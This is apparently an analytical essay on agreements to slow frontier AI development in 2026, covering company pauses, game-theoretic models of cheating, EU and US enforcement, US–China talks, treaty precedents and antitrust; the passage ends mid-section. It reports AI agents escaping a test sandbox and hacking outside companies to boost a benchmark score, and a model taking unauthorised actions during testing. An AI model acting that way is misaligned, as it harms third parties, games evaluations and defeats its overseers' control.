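# Agreements to Slow AI Development: Companies Compared with Rival States

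## What restraint means for companies and for states, and what each tried in 2026

In an agreement to slow AI development, companies or governments promise one another to hold back some of the work on more capable AI systems. A 2023 open letter made the idea widely known. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, its supporters were at first mostly sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace, and the presidents of the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. By early December, no company or government had publicly made a binding commitment to another to slow down.

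A developer or country that slows down alone may lose its place to one that doesn't. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both held back. Courts and regulators could hold companies to a promise, but antitrust law restricts what competitors may promise each other. Investors, limited liability and employees who talk to outsiders also affect whether a promise would last. States can keep more secrets than companies can, and they have no authority above them.

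A frontier developer is an organisation building AI at or near the highest current capability. In a restraint agreement, frontier developers or states commit to one another to slow, cap or stop some part of AI development. The agreement may involve a pause, which stops a defined activity for a time, or pacing, which deliberately slows it. Defection means breaking the agreement, openly or in secret, to gain a lead, which is how many months of progress one developer or country is ahead of another.

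The phrase "some part" matters because a frontier model passes through several stages, and a company can stop any one of them while continuing the others. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large amount of text and other data. They then train it further, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. The company's own staff then start using it, often to help build the next model, and customers usually get it later. A company that halts only public release loses revenue but can still use the model for its own research.

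People worry most about that inside use. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, but writers use the phrase in two senses. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was already starting to happen across the industry, meaning that AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, defines it as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei wrote on 30 November that models cannot yet build their successors on their own but could do so in the near future.

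The self-improvement threshold is the point at which AI can carry on AI research with little human help. Any agreement meant to stop short of it needs a way to tell how close AI is. One measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That is a large effect, but people were still in charge of the research, so it was some way from the threshold.

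### Four forms of restraint

Restraint can take four forms, and they differ in what happens to a party that speeds up again.

- A unilateral pause: one developer stops or slows on its own decision. It owes its rivals nothing and can restart when it likes.
- Parallel conduct without agreement: several developers slow down at about the same time, each watching the others, and none has promised anything. Any of them can return to full speed without breaking its word, though the others will probably follow.
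- An agreement: the parties exchange commitments, so a party that speeds up is defecting.
- A legal mandate: a government orders the slowdown, and a developer that ignores the order breaks the law, whatever its rivals are doing.

Nobody can issue a mandate to a state, but a government that had agreed with other states to slow AI development would have to carry out the agreement at home, most obviously through a mandate. The United States has already used something close to one, though it applied to releasing models rather than training them. As Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further and make the most advanced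 AI illegal.

Most of the slowing in 2026 was unilateral. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It also shut down the model that had taken part in the attack, an unreleased research prototype it had never meant to sell.

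Anthropic disclosed at the start of September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, following two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, pointed out that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause so long as its safety guardrails were followed. Outsiders seem to have learned of the pause only when Anthropic announced it, weeks after it began.

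OpenAI paused again in late September, this time halting training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, reports that the company would restart when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again as other problems came up. OpenAI set no restart date, and it alone would judge whether it had met its condition.

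All three pauses concerned training, and the first two covered only part of it. Both companies traced the trouble to their reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and both used the time to add monitoring that can halt a model in the middle of a task. The pauses were more repairs than attempts to slow the field. The incidents alone can explain the first two, although these came within weeks of each other and could be read as parallel conduct. Some in the industry credited the employees' statement of 28 July, described below, but the dates may not fit. Nolan puts OpenAI's first pause in August, while Condon puts it in July, when the statement had barely appeared or had not appeared at all. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a standards nonprofit, called the pauses a good first step and asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across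 the frontier" in place of ad hoc decisions.

### When cheating pays

A party can defect from a pause only if it has promised to pause. Once parties exchange promises, each has to ask whether the others would gain by cheating, and a small calculation helps answer that question.

Let G be what a party gains if it cheats and nobody catches it in time. Let L be what it loses if somebody does, and let q be the chance that somebody does. "In time" means before the cheat has turned its secret work into a lead that the others cannot undo. Count keeping the agreement as zero. The expected value of cheating is then

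(1 − q) × G − q × L,

which falls below zero, so that cheating fails to pay, when

q > G / (G + L).

With G = 100 and L = 300, the right-hand side is 100/400, so q must exceed 25%. A cheat can expect to gain 20 (80 − 60) at q = 20% and to lose 20 (70 − 90) at q = 30%. Only the ratio of G to L matters, not the units. If nobody can impose any loss, L is zero and the required q rises to 100%, which no inspection system could deliver. If G rises to 900 while L stays at 300, q must exceed 75%.

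First, the formula leaves out fear. It sets the payoff from honesty at zero, which assumes that the other side is honest too. Suppose a party puts the chance of secret cheating by its rival at p, and that falling behind would mean a loss of F, which cheating would avoid. Honesty is then the better choice only when q exceeds (G + pF)/(G + L). With p = 20% and F = 200, the required q rises from 25% to 35%. A party with no particular wish to win may therefore cheat because it fears being cheated. Verification, meaning agreed procedures by which parties check one another's compliance, raises q for a party tempted to cheat and lowers p for an honest one.

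Fear of the danger lowers the q required. Someone who thinks that unrestrained development could end in catastrophe will subtract the expected harm from G. If that takes away 60 of the 100, G falls to 40 and q need only exceed 40/340, about 12%. A party convinced that winning the race would probably destroy it needs no policing at all. But the parties may not share this belief, and q has to be high enough for the least worried of them. Condon reports that President Trump believes fears of AI are overblown.

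The formula has other gaps. Deterrence depends on the value of q that a potential cheater believes, which may be far from the true one. Companies and governments are also made up of many people, and the person who decides to cheat may collect much of G while someone else bears L. The formula also applies only to parties that have already signed an agreement, so it doesn't address whether they would want to sign one.

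### What the companies said and did

The companies' attempt began on 4 June, when the Anthropic Institute, a research body within Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement. Axios reported that the essay made Anthropic the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. Anthropic disclosed at the same time that Claude, its AI model, was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. It argued that the world had no tools for deliberately pacing the acceleration of AI development if it kept compounding, but its call for a mechanism did not oblige it to pause anything.

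The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July, a week after the Hugging Face disclosure. It lists 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, though some news reports put the number above 1,200. They include Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording.

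The signatories asked only for Washington's backing for an international project to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The statement does not commit any company to slow down, then or later, because, it says, each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause, only the option of slowing down later with a third party's support. John Schulman, a signatory and chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added a comment that the companies should start designing mechanisms for pacing development voluntarily, before the government got involved.

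On 11 September, Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. This is conditional restraint, since he was offering to slow down as part of an agreement. The offer leaves open which other developers would take part and how much they would slow down.

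Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day, shortly after a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, he said AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, he warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the whole internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about their dangers. He now argued that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

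Amodei's plan has three steps, and he committed Anthropic only to the first, immediately and without waiting for anyone else. In that step, embedded evaluators, each frontier developer would give an outside team such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, including offices, badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. In the second step, democratic coordination, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. The third step, global coordination, would be between democratic and authoritarian governments, so a company cannot promise it.

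For that last step, he ranked the possible deals by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to Cold War caps on missiles, would be the hardest. He argued that going from extremely fast to only somewhat fast self-improvement gives up little strategic advantage and may add a lot of safety. He also saw a limit to how much companies could slow down in the meantime, because if American developers slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

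*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the endorsements, which all came within nine hours on the same Saturday. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI and who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed working through. None of the three named a rate, a date or an activity that his company would give up. Altman went further on evaluators, calling them a great idea and saying that OpenAI would do the same. He also said that the company need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, and, in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), that the shift would have drawbacks worth accepting.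 OpenAI had just postponed its stock market listing, citing its safety work.

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, everyone would know they had been seeking regulation written to suit them. The challenge was fair, and we can partly answer it from what the companies have done since.

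Anthropic has done the most that outsiders can point to. In October it agreed to independent assessment by METR. By the end of November it had begun working with embedded evaluators, a step that the White House had meanwhile encouraged across the industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that legislation should cover five things: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier generally. He also announced what Anthropic would do without any law:

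- It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment, that is, how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. The delay will grow if the company is not satisfied by January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models, so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported. It has also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model.
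- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable.

The six-week delay is the most substantial of these. Lotz reports that Amodei called it "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers. By that measure he is right, since a company three months ahead would give up half its lead. Anthropic also gained something from the delay, during which it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

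The 14-day wait bears most directly on recursive self-improvement, and it is also the weakest of the three. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic describes the shorter wait as an experiment that it may lengthen, and during the wait the model can still be used for anything except capabilities research. Olle Häggström, a long-standing critic of the race, had likened Amodei's first essay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, now thinks he should have said the driver slows to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. The waits would then add up to 84 days, a calculation that assumes Anthropic's rivals wait as well. An outsider could in principle check whether Anthropic follows the rule, which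 would not be possible with a general promise to be careful.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic hopes to pull the industry towards good practice by leading it, but staying in the lead means racing, which pushes rivals to race too. Amodei concedes the tension. He also still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". That seems slightly at odds with his company's call in June for a pause mechanism, though perhaps wanting a way to pause is different from wanting to use it.

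OpenAI's approach has been more general. In October Altman took employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that he would find it hard to pace the technology at all, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on how. On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles as a starting point for shared standards. The first is that there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, becomes relative to people. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold.

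Altman added that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures grows, in a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). In *People must remain in control of the future*, the Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) notes that OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and he calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". His criticism may be harsh on a first draft, but the proposal does leave the level of the limits to be decided later.

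The two companies also propose different limits. Anthropic's rule sets a waiting period in days, while OpenAI's principles cap ability. A developer could follow either one without the other, so even two companies that both want to slow down would first have to agree on what to limit.

### What the two governments agreed

In September 2026, Trump hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at a three-day summit in Washington, and the White House published the results on 25 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, describes the two that concern AI, which the administration now prefers to call "super intelligence", or SI. One is a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, which is to meet by November to discuss the technology's risks and benefits. The other is a communication channel for incidents, which some have compared to the Cold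 War "red telephone".

Both governments confirmed the plan, Beijing in a one-page statement with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). They have committed to talk and to keep a line open for when something goes wrong, but not to slow, cap or stop anything. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would require using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. A government that kept quiet about an accident could therefore hardly be accused of breaking the agreement. In the same week that OpenAI stopped training its latest models, Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot.

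The two presidents met for the third time in 2026 on 19 November in Shenzhen, for about an hour, on the margins of an Asia-Pacific summit. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the meeting was warm but did not settle the dispute over advanced AI chips. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards in a television interview that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

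This belongs with the easiest deals in Amodei's ranking, bans on a few plainly dangerous uses. It limits what armies do with AI but not how fast anyone builds it. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he said that American developers needed to keep their technological lead. Three days before the meeting, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariff cuts and the trade truce were to be decided.

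## Who can punish a party that breaks the agreement

Neither the companies' pledges nor the two presidents' understandings carry a penalty for breaking them. Many people assume that this matters less for companies, because a government stands above every company and can hold it to its word, while nobody stands above the United States or China. That is a reasonable starting point, but it makes companies easier to restrain only if four things are true together:

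- There is an enforcer, a body such as a court or regulator with power over the party that broke the agreement.
- The enforcer is willing to use that power.
- It finds out about the breach.
- Its penalty comes before the cheat has secured a lead, and is heavy enough to outweigh what the cheat hoped to gain.

If no enforcer exists, or the enforcer will not act, L in the earlier calculation falls to zero, and even near-certain detection will not deter anyone. The chance of detection depends on how visible a project is, which differs greatly between companies and states.

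No current law specifically requires AI developers to keep an agreement to slow development. A court could enforce one as a contract if antitrust law allowed the companies to sign it. Otherwise, a regulator can act only if breaking the agreement also breaks an existing law.

### The European Union's powers

The European Commission has the widest formal powers over frontier developers. Since 2 August, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, supplies misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure it has requested. Under Article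 93 of the EU AI Act, such measures include withdrawing or recalling a model.

Article 93 is also the closest that current law comes to enforcing restraint. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, may open a "structured dialogue" with a developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a serious risk, the Commission may make them binding. A waiting period like Anthropic's 14 days could in principle become a legal duty this way, and several developers could each accept one without promising each other anything. The 2026 pledges did not take this form.

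Whether a fine of 3% of annual turnover deters a company depends on how much it would gain by cheating. If turnover is 100, the largest percentage fine is 3. To deter cheating that would bring a gain of 10, the chance of catching the company in time to prevent that gain has to exceed 10/13, or 77%. For a gain worth a full year's turnover, it has to exceed 97%. A company that makes a fifth of its sales in Europe would lose 23 if it were fined and also lost those sales for a year. The chance needed to deter cheating for a gain of 10 then drops to about 30%. The power to keep a model off the market is therefore a stronger deterrent than the fine.

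The penalties are also slow. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face on 21 July. Both it and Anthropic then voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office judged insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Formal requests for information had followed by October. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and it might open formal proceedings that month or delay the decision until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). After opening proceedings, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's answer before imposing a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase. First cases under a new law tend to be slow, so some of this delay may shrink. But more than four months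 after the disclosure, the Commission had not yet decided whether to open a case, and only a few months usually separate the leading American developers.

The companies may not have broken the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market or into service.

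Pistillo (2025), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, reads both exemptions narrowly in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, though he calls the question open. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". He reads the Act as exempting tests done before a company starts using a model, but as applying once staff use the model for ordinary work, unless the model's sole purpose is science. The law firm Weil presumes the opposite, advising that a model used only internally is generally outside the Act as long as it is not essential to a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. The two views may differ less in practice, because it is hard to argue that a model that writes most of a company's code is not essential to what the company sells. The words "in the Union" could be a bigger obstacle to applying the Act, because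 a developer might keep its most capable model in California.

The exemption best fits research prototypes, which makes OpenAI's case awkward for a regulator. The company's technical report, quoted in Andrš (2026), *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, gave the broadest confirmed role in the attack to an "internal-only research model". Andrš argues that companies cannot assume the Act doesn't cover models they keep in-house. She considers the question especially important for recursive self-improvement, much of which would happen inside the company. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act did require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but might not require a report of the next one. The Commission's authority is therefore weakest over internal research, the activity that matters most to an agreement restraining AI research.

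### American law, and one request from the NSA

Two American states have passed laws that explicitly mention internal use: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared them with the EU's rules and found that both state laws cover risks from internal use but leave trigger words such as "extensively" undefined. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and send confidential summaries of their risk assessments. Neither state has an independent way to verify these reports and summaries.

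The penalties are small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the level above which the law's main duties apply, that is 0.2% of a year's sales, and for the leading companies it is far less. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, having started from $10 million and $30 million in the bill its legislature first passed. (The opposite problem, a penalty larger than everything a company owns, comes up with liability for catastrophes.)

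SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets California penalise them for not following it. If a developer wrote a pause or a speed limit into its framework, the state could enforce it. But the developer may rewrite the framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore remove the speed limit and then speed up without breaking the law.

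The federal government has no such law. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that sets up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) points out that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and the White House withdrew it after David Sacks urged the president to reconsider, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley wants to make the process mandatory through a bill he wrote with Senator Richard Blumenthal. Kwon and Casper found that the bill's enforcement applies only when a developer releases a system externally, so it would not cover research inside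 the companies.

On paper, then, Washington is the weakest of these enforcers, but it has done the most in practice. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the export controls that made Anthropic suspend two of its models came in the same month as the order. The administration later decided to keep the details of its voluntary framework from the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, under something like "a secret regulatory regime" around the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency.

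The clearest test of this informal authority came in the autumn. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies told the government, which asked them to pause the work. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all of them did. But two anonymous sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused at the NSA's request. One source dates Anthropic's pause to October, and both date Google's to November.

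The two companies' joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, does not mention a pause. The companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Altman was more accommodating in a podcast the next day, when he said that decisions about this kind of work were up to the government.

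If Reuters' sources are right, three rival companies stopped a productive line of research for weeks because an agency asked them to, even though no statute backed the request and the agency stated no penalty. The companies had already seen from the export controls in June what the government could do to a company's products. This is good evidence that American companies have an enforcer, and that it can act much faster than the Commission.

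It is weaker evidence that the enforcer would police a general slowdown. The NSA has its own reasons to care about codes, Altman called encryption a special case, and the president has refused to put "brakes" on AI as a whole. The request also did little to reassure the companies about each other, since two well-connected news organisations gave conflicting accounts of who had complied. The NSA is now considering wider restrictions, including security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at major findings, but Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

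American officials can discipline both OpenAI and Google, but they also have no comparable power over a developer in Beijing. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic lost nearly two months to the pause and that, by some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort was doomed because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

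### What states do without an enforcer

Scholars of international relations call the situation of states anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above them. A great power can usually defy international courts and councils. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the court's jurisdiction and then used its Security Council veto, which China also has, to block a resolution calling on it to comply.

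States still keep many agreements, mostly because each can retaliate against the other. Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, explain how this works using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 per round when both hold back and 1 when both race, while a lone cheat gets 5 in the round when it cheats. If cheating ends cooperation for good, the cheat gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round. Let δ be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one, including its doubts about whether there will be a next round. Holding back pays when

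δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

If a party that cheats successfully would get 9 instead of 5, δ must be at least 6/8, or 0.75. Axelrod and Keohane call the influence of later rounds the "shadow of the future". They argue that it is stronger when the stakes are similar from one round to the next, and when each side learns quickly and reliably what the other has done. Both conditions are hard to meet with AI. A single advance might be worth more than all earlier ones, and a government can hide a breach for a long time, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

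Rival states can still hurt each other through reciprocity. In 2025 China answered American tariffs and chip restrictions with controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The two governments then suspended several of their measures for a year. Neither needed a judge to impose the measures, which threatened losses across whole industries, a heavier penalty than the Commission's 3%. So L is above zero between the United States and China even under anarchy, but each has to impose it on the other itself and bear some of the losses.

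That cost makes governments reluctant to punish, and when they do impose economic sanctions, the results are mixed. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, 1990) counted 40 successes in 115 cases. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) re-examined those 40 and accepted only five, mainly because Pape attributed many of the others to force or the threat of force. His test was demanding, since it required large political concessions won by sanctions alone, and cases where the threat of sanctions was enough are harder to detect. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it cannot threaten to impose those restrictions as a punishment. It could, however, offer to relax them in return for restraint and reimpose them after a breach.

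Retaliation also requires each side to tell cheating from self-defence. Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) describes how the steps one state takes to protect itself can make others less safe, even when nobody wants a fight. He thought the problem was worst when attack is easier than defence and when weapons for the two look alike. The cryptography work is a clear example of the second condition. Anthropic and OpenAI look for weaknesses so that defenders have time to fix them, and VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials fear China could steal the results and use them to break encryption. A Chinese official would have no good way to tell from outside which purpose the work served.

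### Sabotage as a substitute

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if one state made a bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than rely on an agreement. They would start by spying and quietly corrupting training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Each state would expect this and so hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They think it already describes the position of the great powers, and that governments can make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

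The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear retaliation punishes an attack after it happens, while sabotage takes away the gain from cheating before the cheating party can use it. If it worked, sabotage would avoid the delay in penalties that weakens the European rules.

Whether sabotage would work is much less certain. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. They argue that a state would have to strike first, on uncertain intelligence, at a project that its rival could spread across many sites, and that the rival might answer with force. Wildeford and Delaney (2025) add in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* that AI progress has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch, so neither side would know exactly when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply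 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence has always involved vague red lines, and that governments can make them clearer by talking.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument on reliability. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A delay of some months might still help states that only want to slow AI development. But an attack might fail or start a war, so it is a poor response to a small breach, and a government with no other threat may let small breaches pass.

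### Treaties that states keep, and one they left

Still, defenders of international law can point out that states mostly comply with treaties. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states that fail to comply usually do so because the rules are unclear or they lack the means to follow them, and that advice and negotiation can fix these problems better than punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) answered them in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They measure a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would have done without it. A shallow treaty requires little, so states comply without enforcement. States can gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs heavier penalties. Governments know this and avoid signing deep treaties they cannot enforce. High compliance may therefore show only that most treaties are shallow. Even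 if the US and China always answered their new incident line, that would be very little evidence that they would comply with a cap on AI research.

Later researchers tested this on the rules of the International Monetary Fund. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) found that governments that had formally promised not to restrict certain foreign payments were more likely to leave them unrestricted. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) argued that most of the governments that signed were already inclined to comply, and that correcting for this removed most of the effect. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins 2005) matched similar countries with one another and still found an effect. Promises between states probably do have some force of their own, but this evidence comes from payment rules, which are very different from an arms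 race.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a closer case. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it and allowed inspectors onto each other's territory, with no higher authority to enforce the terms. The treaty lasted three decades. The United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile, failed to bring Russia back into compliance through years of complaints and sanctions, and left in 2019. Rivals can agree to deep restraint without an enforcer, but once one side cheated, the other's main remedy was to end the treaty.

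North Korea is an example of a state leaving an agreement. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and promised not to build nuclear weapons. In 1992 international inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. Article X of the treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 but suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The following year it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors, and the freeze lasted about eight years. After that deal broke down, North Korea announced in January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, counting its 1993 notice toward the required three months.

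The inspectors had found the problem early, and the Security Council had the power to act, but it did not impose sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. China and Russia, which both have vetoes, had been unwilling to go further before then. The sanctions did serious economic damage but did not make North Korea give up its weapons. The United States or China would be much harder to punish than a poor and isolated country. However, North Korea is the only state ever to announce its withdrawal from a treaty with about 190 members, and the 1994 deal gained eight years of delay without any enforcer.

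Withdrawal clauses like Article X are common in arms control, and governments would probably insist on one in any treaty on AI. If the withdrawing state still has to build a bomb, three months' notice gives its rivals some time to respond. In AI, some estimates put the entire gap between the American and Chinese frontiers at about three months.

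## Whether competing companies may lawfully agree to slow down

No law stopped North Korea or the United States from signing the treaties they later left, but antitrust law may forbid American companies to promise one another that they will slow down. If it does, a court would refuse to enforce such a promise, and the government could punish companies for making it instead of holding them to it.

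### The Sherman Act and output restrictions

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would cover almost any contract, since every contract restrains the people who sign it. Courts therefore read it as banning only unreasonable restraints, and they judge most agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, the defendants can answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

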